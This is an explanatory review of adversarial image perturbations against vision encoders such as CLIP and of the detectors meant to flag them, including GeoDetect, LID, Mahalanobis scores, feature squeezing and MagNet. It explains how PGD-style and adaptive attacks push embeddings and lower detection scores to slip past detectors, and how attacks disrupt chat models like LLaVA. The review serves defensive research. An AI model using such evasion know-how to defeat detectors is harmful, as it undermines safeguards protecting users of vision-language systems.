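# Detecting adversarial perturbations in vision encoders, including attacks confined to image backgrounds

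## What is attacked, what a detector does, and how it is scored

A vision encoder is a neural network that turns an image into an embedding, a vector of numbers that image classifiers, search tools and chat models that accept pictures often use in place of the pixels. An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate, usually small, change to an image's pixels that makes a model err, and a detector tries to flag images that contain one. Detectors are usually tested on perturbations that cover the whole image. An attacker can also change only the background, and it is less clear whether detectors catch that.

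### Vision encoders and CLIP

One of the most widely used encoders is the image half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. Each training step compares every image in a batch of N pairs with every caption in the batch, where N was 32,768. Training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N false ones. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it equals 1 when they point the same way.

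The result can sort images into categories that nobody trained it to recognize. The user writes one caption per category, typically "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder turns each caption into an embedding. The image encoder does the same for the image, and the category whose caption is most similar wins:

predicted class = the k that maximizes cos(φ(x), ψ(tₖ))

Here x is the image, tₖ the caption for category k, φ the image encoder and ψ the text encoder. Scaling the similarities by a learned "temperature" and passing them through a softmax function turns them into probabilities. On ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories, Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of the benchmark's 1.28 million labeled training images.

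The image enters this formula only through φ(x). An attacker who moves φ(x) far from its correct value can therefore disrupt its comparison with every caption without knowing the captions.

The same holds for any other system built on the encoder. There are many, because training an encoder is expensive and downloading one is free. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, two open chat models that accept images, both use CLIP's image encoder with its weights frozen. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked LLaVA by changing each pixel by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255. LLaVA's average score over two captioning and two question-answering benchmarks fell from 76.2 to 2.25.

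That attack used the whole chat model, but attacking the encoder alone takes less computation and does comparable harm. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues computed perturbations that push an image's features away from their original direction, without reference to any task. They limited the average (root-mean-square) change to about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255. Against a small version of DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without captions, such an attack cut classification accuracy from 96.3% to 0.1% and the score for segmentation (labeling every pixel by object) from 81.4 to 11.6. CLIP's accuracy on a variant of ImageNet fell from 55.95% to 0.03%.

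Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, did the same to four newer open chat models, whose encoders make up 1.6% to 18% of the parameters. With changes of up to 5% of the brightness range, at least 93% of the attacked images received a description that no longer matched the original, as judged by a separate language model. Forcing a particular false description was much harder, with success rates of about 2% to 47% depending on the model and the size of the change.

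Schlarmann and colleagues responded by retraining the encoder so that its embeddings move less under attack. One such encoder raised LLaVA's average under the same attack from 2.25 to 33.2, but lowered its average on clean images from 76.2 to 71.1. An attack still removes more than half of the clean performance, so there is still reason to want a detector.

### Perturbations and the standard attacks

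The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x, so the model receives x + δ. The size of δ, measured by a norm, must stay within a budget ε. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines the two most common norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the image, so every pixel may change by up to ε. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a large change at one point leaves less of the budget for others. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that neither norm perfectly measures what people notice. Papers usually give ℓ∞ budgets as fractions such as 2/255 or 8/255, because a standard image file stores each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255.

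*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect of a shift as small as two brightness levels to the way many small changes add up. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, and let m be the average size of its weights. Shift each input by ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, and the sum grows by ε·m·n. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values, so at ε = 2/255 the sum can grow by about 1,180 times the average weight. Random noise of the same strength has almost no such effect, because its contributions mostly cancel. A perturbation is adversarial because of its direction, so a detector that reacts only to the amount of noise in an image is measuring the wrong thing.

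The attacker finds that direction from the gradient, which tells how the model's error would change with each pixel. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, one step is:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

L is the loss, a number that is high when the model is wrong, and α is the step size. The sign function keeps only whether each pixel should go up or down. The projection Π then returns the image to the permitted set, which under an ℓ∞ budget means clipping each value to within ε of the original. The attacker repeats the step tens of times, often starting from a random point inside the budget.

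Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered closely. They took this as evidence that an attacker using gradients will rarely do much better than PGD, which has been the default attack ever since. Their finding concerns the classifier's loss, but an attacker who must also evade a detector has a different objective to optimize.

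A bare encoder has no labels and therefore no classification loss, so the attacker uses the distance between the perturbed image's embedding and the clean image's. Both this distance and its gradient are zero at the clean image, so the first step has no direction. Zini and colleagues therefore start from a copy of the image with imperceptible noise added.

The other attacks that recur in tests of detectors differ from PGD as follows:

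- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step of size ε and stops.
- The attack of Carlini and Wagner looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, by minimizing the size of the change together with a penalty that remains until the label flips.
- DeepFool, from *DeepFool* (2015), also looks for the smallest change, by repeatedly treating the classifier as linear near the current image and stepping to the nearest boundary between classes.
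- AutoAttack runs a fixed sequence of four attacks with no settings to tune, and counts the model as fooled if any of them succeeds.
- Square, which is one of those four, uses no gradients: it tries random square-shaped changes and keeps the ones that make the model's output worse.

Attacks that minimize the change to an image tend to stop just across the boundary between two classes, while PGD runs for a set number of steps and often ends far inside the wrong class. A detector tuned to images from one kind of attack can therefore fail on images from the other.

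### What the attacker knows and where the attacker may act

Published tests make three different assumptions about the attacker's knowledge. In a fixed attack, the attacker has full ("white-box") access to the model, including its weights, but does not account for any detector.

In the second case, the attacker cannot see inside the model or the detector. They can use a transfer attack, which means computing the perturbation on a surrogate model they do have and hoping it also works on the target. Or they can send the target many slightly different images and infer from its answers which changes help. In the third case, an adaptive attack, the attacker knows both the model and the detector and designs the perturbation to get past both at once.

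Attacks made for one encoder often transfer poorly to others. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) attacked one version of CLIP and measured how often the right caption then failed to come up first in a search. It failed in 99% of cases on the attacked encoder, and in 2% to 7% when the same images were given to three other models. But an attacker may not need this kind of transfer, because many products contain a public encoder whose weights anyone can download and attack directly, as Zini and colleagues point out. Such an attacker has white-box access to the encoder but knows nothing about the rest of the product, and quite possibly nothing about its detector.

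Mądry and colleagues describe an attack by the set of perturbations it permits, and that set can restrict location as well as strength. Ordinarily, the attacker may change every pixel in the image, but only slightly. A patch attack can change a small region by any amount, so the result is usually visible, like a sticker. A background-confined attack changes only pixels outside the main object, using a mask that sets the perturbation to zero on the object.

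Any of these attacks can be combined with any level of attacker knowledge. A detection rate measured on fixed attacks on the whole image therefore describes only that combination. Claiming that it also holds for adaptive attacks on the background requires an argument or a new experiment.

### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

A detector computes a score for each incoming image and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. It does not correct the model's answer. The operator decides whether the system refuses a flagged image, passes it to a person or records it for later.

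The threshold sets the trade-off between the detection rate, which is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean images that it flags by mistake. Lowering the threshold raises both. Evaluators usually choose the false-positive rate first. For a rate of 5%, they set the threshold so that 5% of a collection of clean images score above it, then measure the detection rate on attacked images. The real false-positive rate can be quite different if users upload clean images unlike those in the collection, such as blurrier or more heavily compressed ones.

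Many papers instead report AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-positive rate as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. AUROC is convenient because it requires no choice of threshold, but detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of attacks at the false-positive rate an operator can tolerate. For example, one detector might score 90% of attacks above every clean image and the other 10% below every clean image, while another scores 90% of clean images below every attack and the other 10% above every attack. Both have an AUROC of 90%, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the first catches 90% of attacks and the second catches none.

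Low false-positive rates matter because attacks are presumably rare among the images a system receives. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of attacks with a 5% false-positive rate. It flags 95 attacks and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean images, so about 2% of the 5,090 flagged images are attacks.

| False-positive rate | Attacks flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flagged images that are attacks |
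|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 95 | about 10 | 90% |

Even if the detector caught every attack, at 5% false positives the share of flagged images that are attacks would rise only from 1.9% to 2.0%. Test sets with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images hide this problem, because about 95% of the same detector's flags are correct on them. The rate of one attack in 1,000 images is only an illustration. If one image in ten were an attack, 68% of the flags would be correct.

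The 5% of attacks that escape detection are also a concern, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of escaping, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts escaped. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures may do better.

### Altered images and altered outputs

All these rates depend on which images count as adversarial, and studies differ on this. Some count every image that an attack has altered, while others exclude those where the alteration didn't change the model's output.

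Detection rates can differ widely depending on whether they count every altered image or only the mislabeled ones. Silva and colleagues attacked CLIP on 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 8/255. After FGSM, two versions of CLIP still classified 6.7% and 10.2% of the images correctly. After two attacks that only query the model, accuracy was between 40% and 44%. For one of those attacks, 428 of the 1,000 images kept their correct label. A detector that flagged the other 572 but none of these 428 would have a detection rate of 57% if every altered image counts, and 100% if only the mislabeled ones do.

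Ordinary image processing, such as JPEG compression, changes pixels throughout an image but can have little effect on how an encoder classifies it. Pulfer and colleagues found that strong JPEG compression lowered DINOv2's classification accuracy only from 96.3% to 95.8%. A detector that flagged any altered image would therefore flag many harmless uploads.

It is also harder to tell whether an encoder's output has meaningfully changed, because almost any change to the pixels moves the embedding a little. An evaluator has to either set a threshold for that movement or measure its effect on downstream tasks. The effect can differ between tasks. When Pulfer and colleagues designed an attack specifically against segmentation, the segmentation score fell to 9.2, but a classifier using the same encoder still labeled 40.6% of the images correctly.

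Later training can also make an attack harmless. Pulfer and colleagues adapted one copy of the public DINOv2 by training a few small added components, and another by retraining all its weights. Under perturbations computed on the public model, the first copy's accuracy was 10.4% and the second's was 92.4%. Someone who only wants correct labels from the second copy could let nearly all of those images pass, but someone who wants to know that an attacker is at work would want them flagged.

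## Tests on fixed attacks: detectors that read a model's internal features

Each layer of a neural network turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called the layer's features. An encoder's embedding is the output of its last layer. Many detectors read these features instead of the pixels, because a perturbation that changes the model's answer must have a large effect somewhere inside the model, even if it is faint in the pixels.

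These detectors assume that natural images occupy only a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images, and that their features occupy a similar surface in feature space. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, reasoned that a perturbation that doesn't meaningfully change a picture must push it off this surface. They acknowledged that some attacks would still be hard to find. A detector that measures distance can catch an attacked image that ends up far from the part of the surface belonging to its new, wrong class, but it may miss one that ends up very close to that part.

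### Training a second network on attacked images

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small network to a middle layer of an image classifier. Its output p, between 0 and 1, estimates the probability that the image is adversarial and serves as the score. To train it, they froze the classifier, attacked every training image, labeled the originals y = 0 and the attacked copies y = 1, and minimized the cross-entropy:

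loss = −[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

This approach requires many attacked images but no theory of what clean features look like. Metzen and colleagues made 45,000 attacked images for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

Half of the test images were clean and half were attacked, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 80% accurate on every attack that cut the classifier's own accuracy below 30%. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, it was at least 85% accurate in every setting except the weakest version of an iterative ℓ2 attack, where it did no better than guessing. A detector trained on a stronger version of that attack recognized the weak version with 78% accuracy, so the weak attack did leave a trace in the features that the detector trained on it had missed.

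Accuracy also fell when the attack changed. In the ImageNet test, a detector trained on FGSM images was 89% accurate on FGSM and 61% accurate on the ℓ2 version of DeepFool. A detector trained on DeepFool was 85% accurate on DeepFool and 84% accurate on FGSM. Detectors trained on large perturbations did poorly on small ones. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a similar detector that, after training on FGSM, could not detect JSMA, an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels.

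*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) repeated the test of Metzen's detector, which caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version of the detector had a detection rate of 81% and a false-positive rate of 28%. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector defeated it completely.

NEARSIDE, a detector from *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector* (2024), uses a single direction in the embedding space instead of a second network. It checks whether an image's embedding has shifted along the direction in which attacks tend to move embeddings. Its test set contains 4,000 pairs of clean and attacked images, and the attacks make the chat models LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 give harmful answers. NEARSIDE needs far less training than Metzen's network, but it could miss an attack that moves embeddings in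 some other direction.

### Measuring the distance from clean images

Other detectors describe where clean images lie in feature space and flag whatever lies elsewhere. Feinman and colleagues did this with kernel density, which is high when many clean images are nearby:

K(x) = Σᵢ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

Here φ(x) is the output of the classifier's last hidden layer, and the sum runs over all training images xᵢ of the class that the model predicts for x. The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution shrinks with distance. A low K is suspicious because it means the image doesn't resemble the training images of its predicted class.

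Their second score uses dropout, a training technique that switches off random units of the network. Feinman and colleagues left it on at test time, ran each image through the network T = 50 times, and measured how much the outputs ŷₜ varied:

U(x) = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ŷₜ‖² − ‖ (1/T) · Σₜ ŷₜ ‖²

A high U means that the model is uncertain. The two scores catch different attacks. In a test on CIFAR-10 with an iterated version of FGSM, uncertainty rose for 83% of the images and density fell for 76% when the attack stopped as soon as the label changed. When the attack continued well past that point, density fell for 99% of the images but uncertainty rose for only 4%, because the longer attack had pushed the images so far into the wrong class that the model was confident about them.

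Feinman and colleagues combined the two scores with logistic regression, which finds the weighting that best separates attacked images from the rest. The AUROC over all attacks was 92.6% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 90.2% on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. The unattacked images included some with random noise as large as the perturbations, so the detector could not succeed by reacting to noise alone. Results varied by attack. On CIFAR-10, AUROC was 72.2% for FGSM and 95.4% for the longer iterated attack. The method needs labeled clean images, a classifier trained with dropout, and attacked images to fit the regression.

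A simpler score is the average distance to the k nearest clean images:

kNN(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ rᵢ

where rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest one. It needs only clean images, without labels. It ignores how the neighbors are arranged, which Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, considered more informative. Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, estimates how many dimensions the data fill around a point. Let F(r) be the share of the data within distance r of the point. LID is the value that r · F′(r) / F(r) approaches as r shrinks to zero. If the data fill m dimensions evenly, F(r) grows in proportion to rᵐ and the formula gives exactly m. The estimate from k neighbors is:

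LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σᵢ log( rᵢ / rₖ ) ]⁻¹

In many dimensions, most neighbors within a given radius are nearly that full radius away, so their distances are almost equal, the logarithms are close to zero and LID is high. The table gives two invented points with four neighbors each.

| Point | Distances to the four nearest clean images | k-NN score | LID |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
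| B | 2.2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8 | 2.5 | 8.5 |

LID distinguishes A from B, but the k-NN score does not. Ma and colleagues constructed a similar case in which a clean point and an adversarial point had the same kernel density and the same average neighbor distance, but their LIDs were 1.53 and 4.36, respectively.

They expected attacks to raise LID because an attacker can change every pixel independently, while natural images vary in far fewer ways. An attacked image also tends to have neighbors from more than one class, which together span more dimensions than any one class. To reduce computation, they compared each image with a random batch of clean ones. A batch of 100 with k = 20 was enough to separate attacked images from clean ones. Their detector computes LID at every layer and combines the values by logistic regression, trained on clean, noisy and attacked images. It generally beat kernel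 density and other earlier scores on five attacks and three datasets.

Ma and colleagues used the attacks at their default settings and called the results preliminary. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, then varied how confidently the attacked images were misclassified and tried attacks computed on a different network. They concluded that LID had only a limited ability to characterize adversarial images.

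The Mahalanobis distance takes into account that clean features vary more in some directions than in others. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) defines it at each layer as the distance to the nearest class:

M(x) = min over classes c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the layer's output and μ_c is the average output for clean images of class c. The covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together.

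Suppose a layer has two features and one class, centered at zero. Among clean images, the first feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the second has one of 0.2, so Σ has 4 and 0.04 on its diagonal. An image at (3, 0) is 3 units from the center, and its score is 3²/4 = 2.25. An image at (0, 1) is 1 unit away, but its score is 1²/0.04 = 25. The second image is far more suspicious because clean images vary so little in that direction.

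The method also shifts the image by a small step that reduces its distance to the nearest class, measures the distance again and combines the distances from all the layers by logistic regression. It needs labeled clean images to compute the averages and the covariance, and both clean and attacked images to fit the regression. It assumes that each class forms a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud in feature space. *A Simple Unified Framework* checked this assumption by assigning images to the class with the nearest cloud. According to the survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), this worked about as well as the network's own output layer or better.

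### GeoDetect and its theorem

The tests from 2017 and 2018 used classifiers trained on labeled images, which are now mainly of historical interest. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDetect*, applied the same scores to two versions of CLIP and to ALBEF and TCL, two models that feed the image and text embeddings into a further network that fuses them. For each incoming image, they draw a random batch of 64 or 128 clean images and compute one of four scores:

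- The k-NN score is the average distance from the image's embedding to its 10 nearest neighbors in the batch.
- The LID score uses 40 or 100 neighbors at several layers and combines the layers by logistic regression. In ALBEF and TCL, it also reads the fused embedding.
- The kernel density score averages a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.1 over the batch.
- The Mahalanobis score measures the distance from the mean of the clean embeddings, scaled by their covariance.

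The last two formulas contain no class labels, but Hasanebrahimi and colleagues left both scores out of their image-search tests because those datasets have no labels. It is therefore unclear whether they computed the scores separately for each class.

They argue that these scores suit CLIP-like encoders because the clean embeddings are anisotropic, which means that they vary widely in a few directions and very little in the rest. Earlier work had found that CLIP's embeddings occupy a narrow cone. To compare models, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used the effective rank, which estimates how many directions a set of embeddings really uses:

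effective rank = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ · log pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the i-th singular value of the matrix of embeddings, divided by the sum of all of them. If every direction counts equally, the effective rank is the full number of dimensions D, and if one direction dominates, it is close to 1. They divided the result by log D and found lower values for all the vision-language models than for a classifier trained on ImageNet. Part of that difference could come from the scaling. Perfectly even embeddings would score D / log D, which grows with D, so a model with shorter embeddings tends to score lower anyway. A second measure, which doesn't have this particular problem, also found ALBEF more anisotropic than the classifier.

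They prove that an attack moves an embedding farther, on average, from randomly chosen clean embeddings. They assume that the covariance Σ of the clean embeddings has very unequal eigenvalues, that clean embeddings lie within a small distance α of a manifold, and that both clean and attacked embeddings follow Gaussian distributions.

The attacker in this theory wants the distribution of attacked embeddings to differ as much as possible from that of clean ones. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues treat this as roughly the same as maximizing (z′ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z′ − z), the squared Mahalanobis length of the shift from the clean embedding z to the attacked embedding z′. With a constraint on the attacker, whose strength enters through a number λ > 0, they obtain:

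z′ = λ · (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · z

From this they argue that z′ lies at least some distance γ from the manifold. The theorem then states that if γ > 3α,

E‖z′ − u‖ > E‖z − u‖

where u is a random clean embedding and E denotes the average over u.

The condition γ > 3α alone does not guarantee this result. Suppose clean embeddings are spread evenly along a straight line 20 units long, so that α = 0. On average, two random clean embeddings are 6.7 units apart, but a point that has left the manifold and sits 1 unit above the middle of the line is only 5.2 units from a random clean embedding. The formula for z′ makes such cases plausible, because it shrinks every component of z toward zero and shrinks the directions of highest variance the most. The result needs a further condition, such as that clean embeddings lie close together compared with how far an attack moves them.

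The theorem also concerns averages, and two groups of images can have different average distances and still overlap heavily. Measurements on a version of CLIP support the idea more strongly. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues reconstructed embeddings from the 10 directions in which clean embeddings vary most, and the error was larger for attacked images. Attacked embeddings also varied more in the directions in which clean ones hardly vary.

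### How well GeoDetect separated clean from attacked images

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues ran PGD-style attacks for 10 steps with a budget of 8/255. One attack targets only the image embedding. Another, Co-Attack, perturbs the image and also changes one word or word fragment of the text. A third targets the fused embedding, which only ALBEF and TCL have. The table gives the AUROC of each score when the models classified ImageNet images. The CLIP model has a ResNet-50 image encoder.

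| Model | Target of the attack | k-NN | LID | Mahalanobis | Kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Image embedding | 99.7% | 99.3% | 96.6% | 98.7% |
| CLIP | Image and text | 99.7% | 99.5% | 97.3% | 99.3% |
| ALBEF | Image embedding | 98.6% | 91.9% | 99.9% | 96.8% |
| ALBEF | Fused embedding | 51.9% | 78.8% | 81.4% | 66.8% |
| ALBEF | Image and text | 98.6% | 93.9% | 99.9% | 96.7% |

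On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, all four scores separated attacked from clean images perfectly for this version of CLIP. On ImageNet, when set to catch 95% of the attacks on the image embedding, k-NN wrongly flagged 1.6% of clean images, LID 1.9%, kernel density 7.2% and Mahalanobis 9.3%.

No score was best across all models and attacks. k-NN did best on CLIP, but on ALBEF it was barely better than guessing when the attack targeted the fused embedding. MCM, an older score based on how well the image matches its candidate captions, reached 63.0% on that attack.

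The image search tests used Flickr30k and COCO, two collections of captioned photographs. k-NN reached at least 99.5% on both versions of CLIP, but scored 32.9% and 33.9% on TCL when the attack targeted the fused embedding. Scores this far below 50% mean that attacked images were usually closer to their clean neighbors than clean images were, the opposite of what the geometric argument predicts. The attack disturbed the fused embedding, but k-NN used only the image embedding. A detector needs to use the part of the model that the attack disturbs. LID, which also uses the fused embedding, reached 84.7% and 84.0% on the same attacks.

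These figures measure how well the scores separate clean images from images made with the particular attacks the researchers ran. The researchers trained LID's regression on 80% of the images, including ones made with the same attack, and tested it on the other 20%. The k-NN, kernel density and Mahalanobis scores need attacked images only to set a threshold, which doesn't affect AUROC, so their results are less likely than LID's to depend on training on the same attack.

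Even a perfect AUROC doesn't establish how well a score would detect untested attacks. The main tests used a budget of 8/255, for example, but Schlarmann and colleagues needed only 2/255 to ruin LLaVA's answers, and Metzen and colleagues found smaller perturbations harder to detect. GeoDetect's theory also doesn't cover an attacker who steers an image's embedding toward that of another ordinary image. Such an attack aims for the middle of the clean region, where harmless images are expected under all four scores.

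### GeoDetect's tests against attackers who know the detector

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested attackers who know which score the detector uses. These attackers maximize:

L(z, z′) − 0.1 · score(z′)

The first term rewards moving the embedding away from its clean value, as before, and the second penalizes a high detection score. The attacker and the detector use different batches of clean images, so the attacker cannot exploit the exact neighbors the detector will use. The table gives the AUROC before and after this change for attacks on the image embedding. ViT-B/16 is the other version of CLIP.

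| Model | k-NN, Flickr30k | k-NN, COCO | LID, Flickr30k | LID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | 100.0 → 67.8% | 100.0 → 74.5% | 98.5 → 83.8% | 99.5 → 93.1% |
| CLIP (ViT-B/16) | 100.0 → 61.2% | 100.0 → 68.4% | 99.4 → 31.6% | 100.0 → 83.8% |
| ALBEF | 99.8 → 51.4% | 98.5 → 71.5% | 95.0 → 71.8% | 91.8 → 89.9% |
| TCL | 96.1 → 51.3% | 98.0 → 74.2% | 90.9 → 77.2% | 89.3 → 88.7% |

The paper concludes that GeoDetect remains robust. That is fair for LID on COCO, where AUROC stayed above 83%. But k-NN's AUROC fell from near-perfect to between 51% and 75%, and LID's fell to 31.6% on Flickr30k with the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP.

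Detection improved in some cases. When the attack targeted ALBEF's fused embedding on Flickr30k, LID's AUROC rose from 74.3% to 89.8%. This attack may have been poorly optimized, since an attacker who knows the detector could always use the original attack and be no easier to detect. The tests on ALBEF and TCL also used smaller batches and fewer neighbors for LID than the original tests, so the before and after figures are not strictly comparable.

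Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report that GeoDetect was also robust when they varied the attack's backbone, when they used SGA (an improved version of Co-Attack), and when they used an adaptive attack that alternates between fooling the model and lowering the detection score. But they also describe the results in the table as robust, so their use of the word does not rule out large drops. Their adaptive results are best read as upper limits on how well the detection scores hold up, because a real attacker could try penalty weights other than 0.1 and keep the most effective one.

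## Tests on fixed attacks: detectors that compare a model's answers before and after a change

Some detectors make a mild change to the incoming image, run the model on both versions and measure how far the answer moves. They don't need a description of where clean images lie in feature space. A model can usually still recognize a cat in a photograph that has been slightly blurred. But an attacker tunes a perturbation to one exact arrangement of pixels, so the same blurring may disrupt it and restore the answer the model would give for the clean image. The detector can use almost any change that leaves the subject recognizable, such as reducing the color depth, adding noise or a border, or removing the background.

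Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) point out in *Feature Squeezing* that the change has to undo the attack while barely affecting the model's answers on clean images. These requirements conflict, because a stronger change undoes more attacks but also alters the model's answers on more clean images.

### Feature squeezing

Xu and colleagues called their changes "squeezers", because each one turns many slightly different images into the same image. They used three:

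- Bit-depth reduction rounds every color value to one of a few levels.
- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window, often 2 by 2 pixels.
- Non-local means replaces each small patch with an average of similar patches from a wider area.

Rounding to 5 bits leaves 32 brightness levels, about 8 apart on the usual scale of 0 to 255. This erases many small changes but enlarges a few. Pixels at 100 and 102 both become 99, so an attacker's change from one to the other disappears, but a change from 102 to 104 becomes a change from 99 to 107.

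The detector compares the model's class probabilities p before and after each squeezer q, and keeps the largest difference:

score(x) = max over q of ‖p(x) − p(q(x))‖₁

The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences, so the score runs from 0 for identical answers to 2 for full confidence in two different classes. The table gives invented probabilities for "cat", "dog" and "fox", with two squeezers. All four images show a cat.

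| Image | Original | After rounding | After smoothing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | 0.88, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Attacked, just inside "dog" | 0.20, 0.75, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.11, 0.04 | 1.30 |
| Attacked, deep inside "dog" | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.97, 0.01 | 0.10, 0.88, 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Clean but blurry | 0.75, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.12, 0.82, 0.06 | 1.26 |

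For the second image, smoothing moves the probabilities by 0.65, 0.64 and 0.01, which add up to 1.30. This exceeds 1.21, the threshold Xu and colleagues used for ImageNet, so the detector flags the image. It misses the third image because the squeezers are too weak to restore the original answer, and it wrongly flags the fourth.

Xu and colleagues used only clean images to set the threshold, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 5%. They tested the detector on other clean images and on up to eleven attacks per dataset, starting from 100 images for each attack. They computed detection rates only on the attacked images that fooled the classifier.

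| Dataset | Detection rate | False-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 4.0% | 99.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.5% | 4.9% | 95.7% |
| ImageNet | 85.9% | 8.3% | 94.2% |

These averages depend on the mix of attacks. On ImageNet, the detector caught at least 91% of the images from every version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, but only 64% from an iterated FGSM (essentially PGD without the random start) and 43% from FGSM. On CIFAR-10, it caught 55% from the iterated FGSM and 21% from FGSM. Six of the nine ImageNet attacks were versions of Carlini and Wagner's, so an attacker who used PGD, the usual choice against encoders, would evade the detector far more often than the average suggests.

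Xu and colleagues suspected that their squeezers could handle only small perturbations. If so, the limit is very low, because the iterated attack changed each pixel value in the ImageNet images by at most about 1/255.

They also tried an attack that lowers the detection score while fooling the classifier, but only on MNIST. It succeeded on 68% of images when it could change pixels by any amount, and on 1% when they limited each pixel's change to 0.3 of the brightness range. They seem to have clipped finished perturbations to that limit instead of searching for the best attack within it, so 1% is probably too low. Randomizing the rounding cutoff reduced the unlimited attack's success from 68% to 17%, but optimizing the attack against three cutoffs at once raised it to 46.5%. The researchers who devised this attack had already defeated an earlier version of the detector on every image they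 tried.

### MagNet

A fixed squeezer treats every kind of image alike. Meng and Chen (2017), in *MagNet*, trained the change instead. Their autoencoder is a network that encodes an image and then reconstructs it. They trained it only on clean images, so it should reproduce those well and attacked images less well. For an image x with reconstruction ae(x), they computed two scores:

E(x) = ‖x − ae(x)‖

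D(x) = JSD( p(x), p(ae(x)) )

E compares pixels, while D compares the classifier's answers using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical. Meng and Chen found that D could be large even when the reconstruction looked accurate.

D can be close to zero even when reconstruction greatly changes the classifier's logits, the raw scores it converts into probabilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two classes and the top logit leads the other by 10 before reconstruction and by 6 afterward. The top probabilities are 0.99995 and 0.9975, which are almost equal. Meng and Chen therefore divided the logits by a temperature of 10 or 40 before converting them to probabilities. At a temperature of 10, the top probabilities become 0.73 and 0.65, which are easier to tell apart.

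MagNet also passes a reconstruction of every unflagged image to the classifier, to try to remove small perturbations. Meng and Chen therefore counted an attacked image as a success if MagNet flagged it or the classifier labeled its reconstruction correctly. By that measure, MagNet succeeded on at least 99% of images for nine of ten attacks on MNIST, and on 76% to 100% for the ten attacks on CIFAR-10. Detection rates alone are lower. In tests by Xu and colleagues on their own attacks, MagNet caught 95.6% of the successful ones on MNIST and 50.5% on CIFAR-10. At the same false-positive rates as MagNet (0.4% on MNIST and 1.3% on CIFAR-10), feature squeezing caught 78.8% and 61.9%.

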